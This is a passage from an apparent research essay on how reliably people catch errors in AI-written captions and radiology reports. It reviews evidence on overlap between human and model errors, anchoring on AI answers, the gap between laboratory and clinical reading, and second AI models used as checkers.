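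Checkers of AI text may also have little time per item. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* cites average reading times of 35 and 76 seconds for mammograms in the UK's screening programme. A person who spent 35 seconds on a caption with ten statements would have 3.5 seconds for each, with none left to look for omissions. Mammograms show the same standard views of the breast every time, which helps experts read them quickly, whereas someone checking captions may go from an image of a supermarket shelf to one of a bus timetable.

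People under such pressure look for shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use AI agents to write software. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

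The arithmetic for two radiologists also applies to a person and a model that judge the same images separately. If each is wrong about a share m of them and the correlation between their errors is r, the person will be right about

(1 − m)(1 − r)

of the images that the model gets wrong. This sets a rough limit on the catch rate of someone who looks independently, and it assumes that they then notice every disagreement with the model.

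There are reasons to expect a low correlation between human and model errors. Amoei and colleagues point out that doctors' errors are related to fatigue, burnout and the cases they have seen recently. Language models invent content, change their answers when the same information is reordered, and may contradict themselves when asked the same question twice. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found that newer models make fewer errors of every type in image descriptions than older ones. The type of error that remained significant suggests that models sometimes base a description on different parts of the image than people do.

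But some images are hard for everyone, and the way a task is set can also make people and models miss the same things. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that models given a narrow task omit safety-critical things that they can otherwise report, much as radiologists searching for lung nodules missed a breast mass. If the hospital gives the model and the radiologist the same narrow question, they are more likely to overlook the same findings.

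Measured overlaps between people's errors and models' errors are mostly moderate. *LAION-C* (2025) tested people and image-recognition models on images unlike those in the models' training data. The kappa for their errors, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. If the person and the model were each wrong 20% of the time, the person would be right on 68% of the model's errors at a kappa of 0.15 and on 44% at 0.45. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people with VLMs on chart reading. The models' errors resembled people's errors much less than people's errors resembled each other.

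Breast cancer studies show more overlap between the cancers that are hard for radiologists to detect and those that are hard for AI. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening. One model missed 17% of these cancers and 10% of those the radiologists had detected. The other missed 20% and 13%, respectively. Both models found most of the cancers the radiologists had missed, but they were more likely to miss these than the ones the radiologists had detected.

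Human readers, however, often miss the same cancers as an AI. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* identified 13 cancerous lesions that an AI had failed to locate. The median share of human readers who also missed them was 62.6%. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, human second readers missed 45 cancers, 32 of which the AI that read first had also missed. Neither system writes text, and a VLM's omissions may overlap less with a radiologist's, but researchers have yet to measure this on ordinary hospital cases.

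### The overlap grows when people see the AI's answer

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the natural overlap and the effect of showing people help from an AI. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including some about facts, reasoning and whether an AI was being deceptive. Groups of three people decided each answer by majority vote. Without help, the groups were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the model was right on 65.3%.

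Both were wrong on the same questions about 22% of the time, compared with 13% if their errors had been unrelated. On a part of the collection set aside for testing, the correlation was 0.41 between human and model errors and 0.60 between the two AI models' errors. A person was therefore more likely than a second model to be right where the first model was wrong.

Much of this advantage disappeared when people saw three candidate answers from the AI. On questions that the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a different kind of help from another model, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy changed by two points or less because people did better on the questions that the models got right. Shi and colleagues do not treat the comparison as proof that the help caused the change, and the tasks involved text rather than images. Still, as with missing marks on mammograms,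 people became less able to correct the AI where it was wrong.

A low overlap between the model's errors and the clinicians' therefore helps only if the checker forms their own view. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure this overlap before buying a system, by having clinicians and the model judge the same cases separately. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, the model is wrong on 7.5%, the clinicians on 9.5%, and both on 1.5%. That shared error rate is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected by chance, but the clinicians are still right on 80% of the cases the model gets wrong.

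One of their suggested rules is to reject a model that shares more than 1.2 times the expected number of errors with clinicians. By their own calculation, a model whose errors were unrelated to the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An easier measure to use would be how often clinicians are right when the model is wrong. In the example, that estimate is based on 75 model errors and has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

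### How far laboratory results apply to ordinary work

The radiology evidence comes largely from reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a prepared set of images. In 2008, Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had read in the clinic, mixed with others that none of them had seen. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic (P = 0.035, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 3.5% of the time). They had also differed less from one another there (P < 0.01). This laboratory effect suggests that experiments can make radiologists look worse and more variable than they are at work.

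Later studies make the size of the effect harder to judge. Miglioretti and colleagues compared 83 radiologists' work with their performance on test sets of 109 or 110 mammograms. Average sensitivity was 87% in the clinic and 69% on the test sets, but the mammograms were different. When radiologists first read the test mammograms in the clinic, sensitivity was 73 to 83%, almost the same as the 72 to 83% on the test sets. Harder cases therefore seem to explain most of the gap, although other radiologists had done most of those first readings.

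The same study found that tests are a poor way to identify the best readers. On test sets with 15 cancers that were harder to detect, radiologists' sensitivity correlated at 0.46 with their sensitivity at work. On sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero. A hospital that uses a test with many errors to choose who checks AI drafts might therefore choose the wrong people.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found reasonable agreement between the clinic and tests in which ten expert readers reread their own cases. Any change in sensitivity was an increase in the test, the opposite of Gur's result. However, the researchers had aimed to give each reader ten cancers that reader had found in the clinic and ten they had missed, which would fix clinical sensitivity at 50%. Some of those misses must have been momentary lapses, so the readers would probably have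 done better on a second reading in any setting.

The room doesn't seem to matter much. When Soh's readers had the patient's earlier images, they did about equally well in their own clinic and in a laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* likewise found no significant overall difference between 325 test readings at workshops and 237 at the readers' workplaces. The mix of cases and the lack of consequences are therefore more likely causes. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that their radiologists knew a mistake would have no legal, financial or ethical repercussions.

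These experiments have known biases. They include far more disease than a screening service sees, which probably makes readers catch a larger share of it because of the prevalence effect. In Bernstein's and Taib's studies, readers always read without AI first, so practice may have hidden some of the harm from wrong advice, or a growing reluctance to report anything may have exaggerated it. Only studies that vary the order can separate these effects.

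The studies also include few images on which the AI is wrong. Bernstein's result for missed cancers comes from four X-rays and Taib's from 14 mammograms. Recruiting more radiologists would not fix this, because those few images might be unusually easy or hard to misjudge.

### Models change faster than the studies

The radiologists in Miglioretti's study took their tests between 2008 and 2011, using mammograms from 2000 to 2003, and the results appeared in 2017. AI models go out of date much faster than that. *HalDec-Bench* used captions from GPT-5 and Gemini 3, but by October 2026 *From Seeing to Reporting* was testing GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8. A hospital buying a system now can learn little about its error rate from a study of an earlier system.

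Findings about the human reader should last longer, since people's eyes and habits change slowly. But Wu and Wolfe warn that lessons from films may apply only loosely to newer kinds of imaging, and the same caution makes sense for new kinds of AI output. Newer models also make rarer, subtler errors, which should lower the catch rate. Amoei and colleagues recommend repeating the audit after every significant update.

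### Letting an AI do the checking

A defender of AI drafts could accept all this and argue that a person needn't do the whole job. A second AI could search for omissions, and the person could verify what it flags. Some errors are easier to verify than to find, and software does not get tired after many images.

The choice of second AI matters when disagreement between two answers is used to flag errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* tested models that had to click on the right point in an image. GPT-6.1 clicked in the wrong place 23 times. A second attempt by the same model disagreed with 4 of those clicks, while a different model disagreed with 14. The different model caught more errors partly because it flagged more clicks overall. When both methods flagged the same share of clicks, the different model caught 9 errors and the same model caught 6.

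Saito and colleagues found that combining scores from two models usually improved the detection of errors in captions. Keeping only the 20% of sentences that one model scored highest for accuracy lowered the error rate in GPT-4o's captions to 5%. This filtering is useful for choosing training data, but a hospital can't discard four fifths of a report. The models were poor at detecting wrong counts and directions, so a person could usefully concentrate on those. The models also tended to give higher scores to sentences near the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct.

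Checking an answer isn't necessarily easier for a model than producing one. A model that can't count the chairs in an image, for example, probably won't notice that another model has miscounted them. *MMErroR* (2026) gave vision-language models flawed reasoning about images and asked what type of error it contained. When a model identified the error correctly, it was also more likely to answer the original question correctly.

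Medical images are harder still. In *RADAR*, Sun and colleagues asked models to judge proposed changes to CT reports, and about half of the changes were false. The best setup was right 69% of the time, compared with 48% for agreeing with every change. On the real changes, nearly all of which were justified, the best setup was right 80% of the time, compared with 86% for agreeing with every change.

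An AI checker can also lose its independence. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial of diagnosis. When the model answered after the clinician, it listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A second AI should therefore examine the man's X-ray before it receives the draft.

If the AI finds the nodule, the radiologist knows where to look and can check a reported finding instead of having to notice a missing one. The radiologist still has to judge the finding correctly. In the double-reading study with 45 human misses, the second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had flagged.

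The table gives the likely effect of each difference on the catch rate, compared with a specialist searching a scan:

| Difference | Likely effect on the catch rate | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The text names something to check | Higher for unsupported statements, no direct help with omissions | Moderate, but mostly from medical images with marked locations |
| The error is in plain sight | Higher, if the checker actually looks or counts | Weak |
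| General reviewers do the checking | Lower on specialised images, perhaps no change on everyday ones | Weak |
| "Important" has no agreed meaning | Lower, and harder to measure | Moderate for disagreement between people, weak for the effect on catch rates |
| No biopsy or follow-up | Unclear, since radiologists get little feedback either and another person can settle many caption errors | Weak |
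| Many statements and little time | Lower, especially for omissions | Weak |
| Models and people make partly different errors | Higher, if the checker looks independently | Moderate for text and image recognition, weak for VLM reports |
| Newer models make fewer and subtler errors | Lower, though fewer errors may get through in total | Moderate |
| The figures come from test sets | Ordinary catch rates are probably lower where tests contain many more errors; other laboratory effects are unclear | Moderate for the mix of cases, conflicting for the rest |
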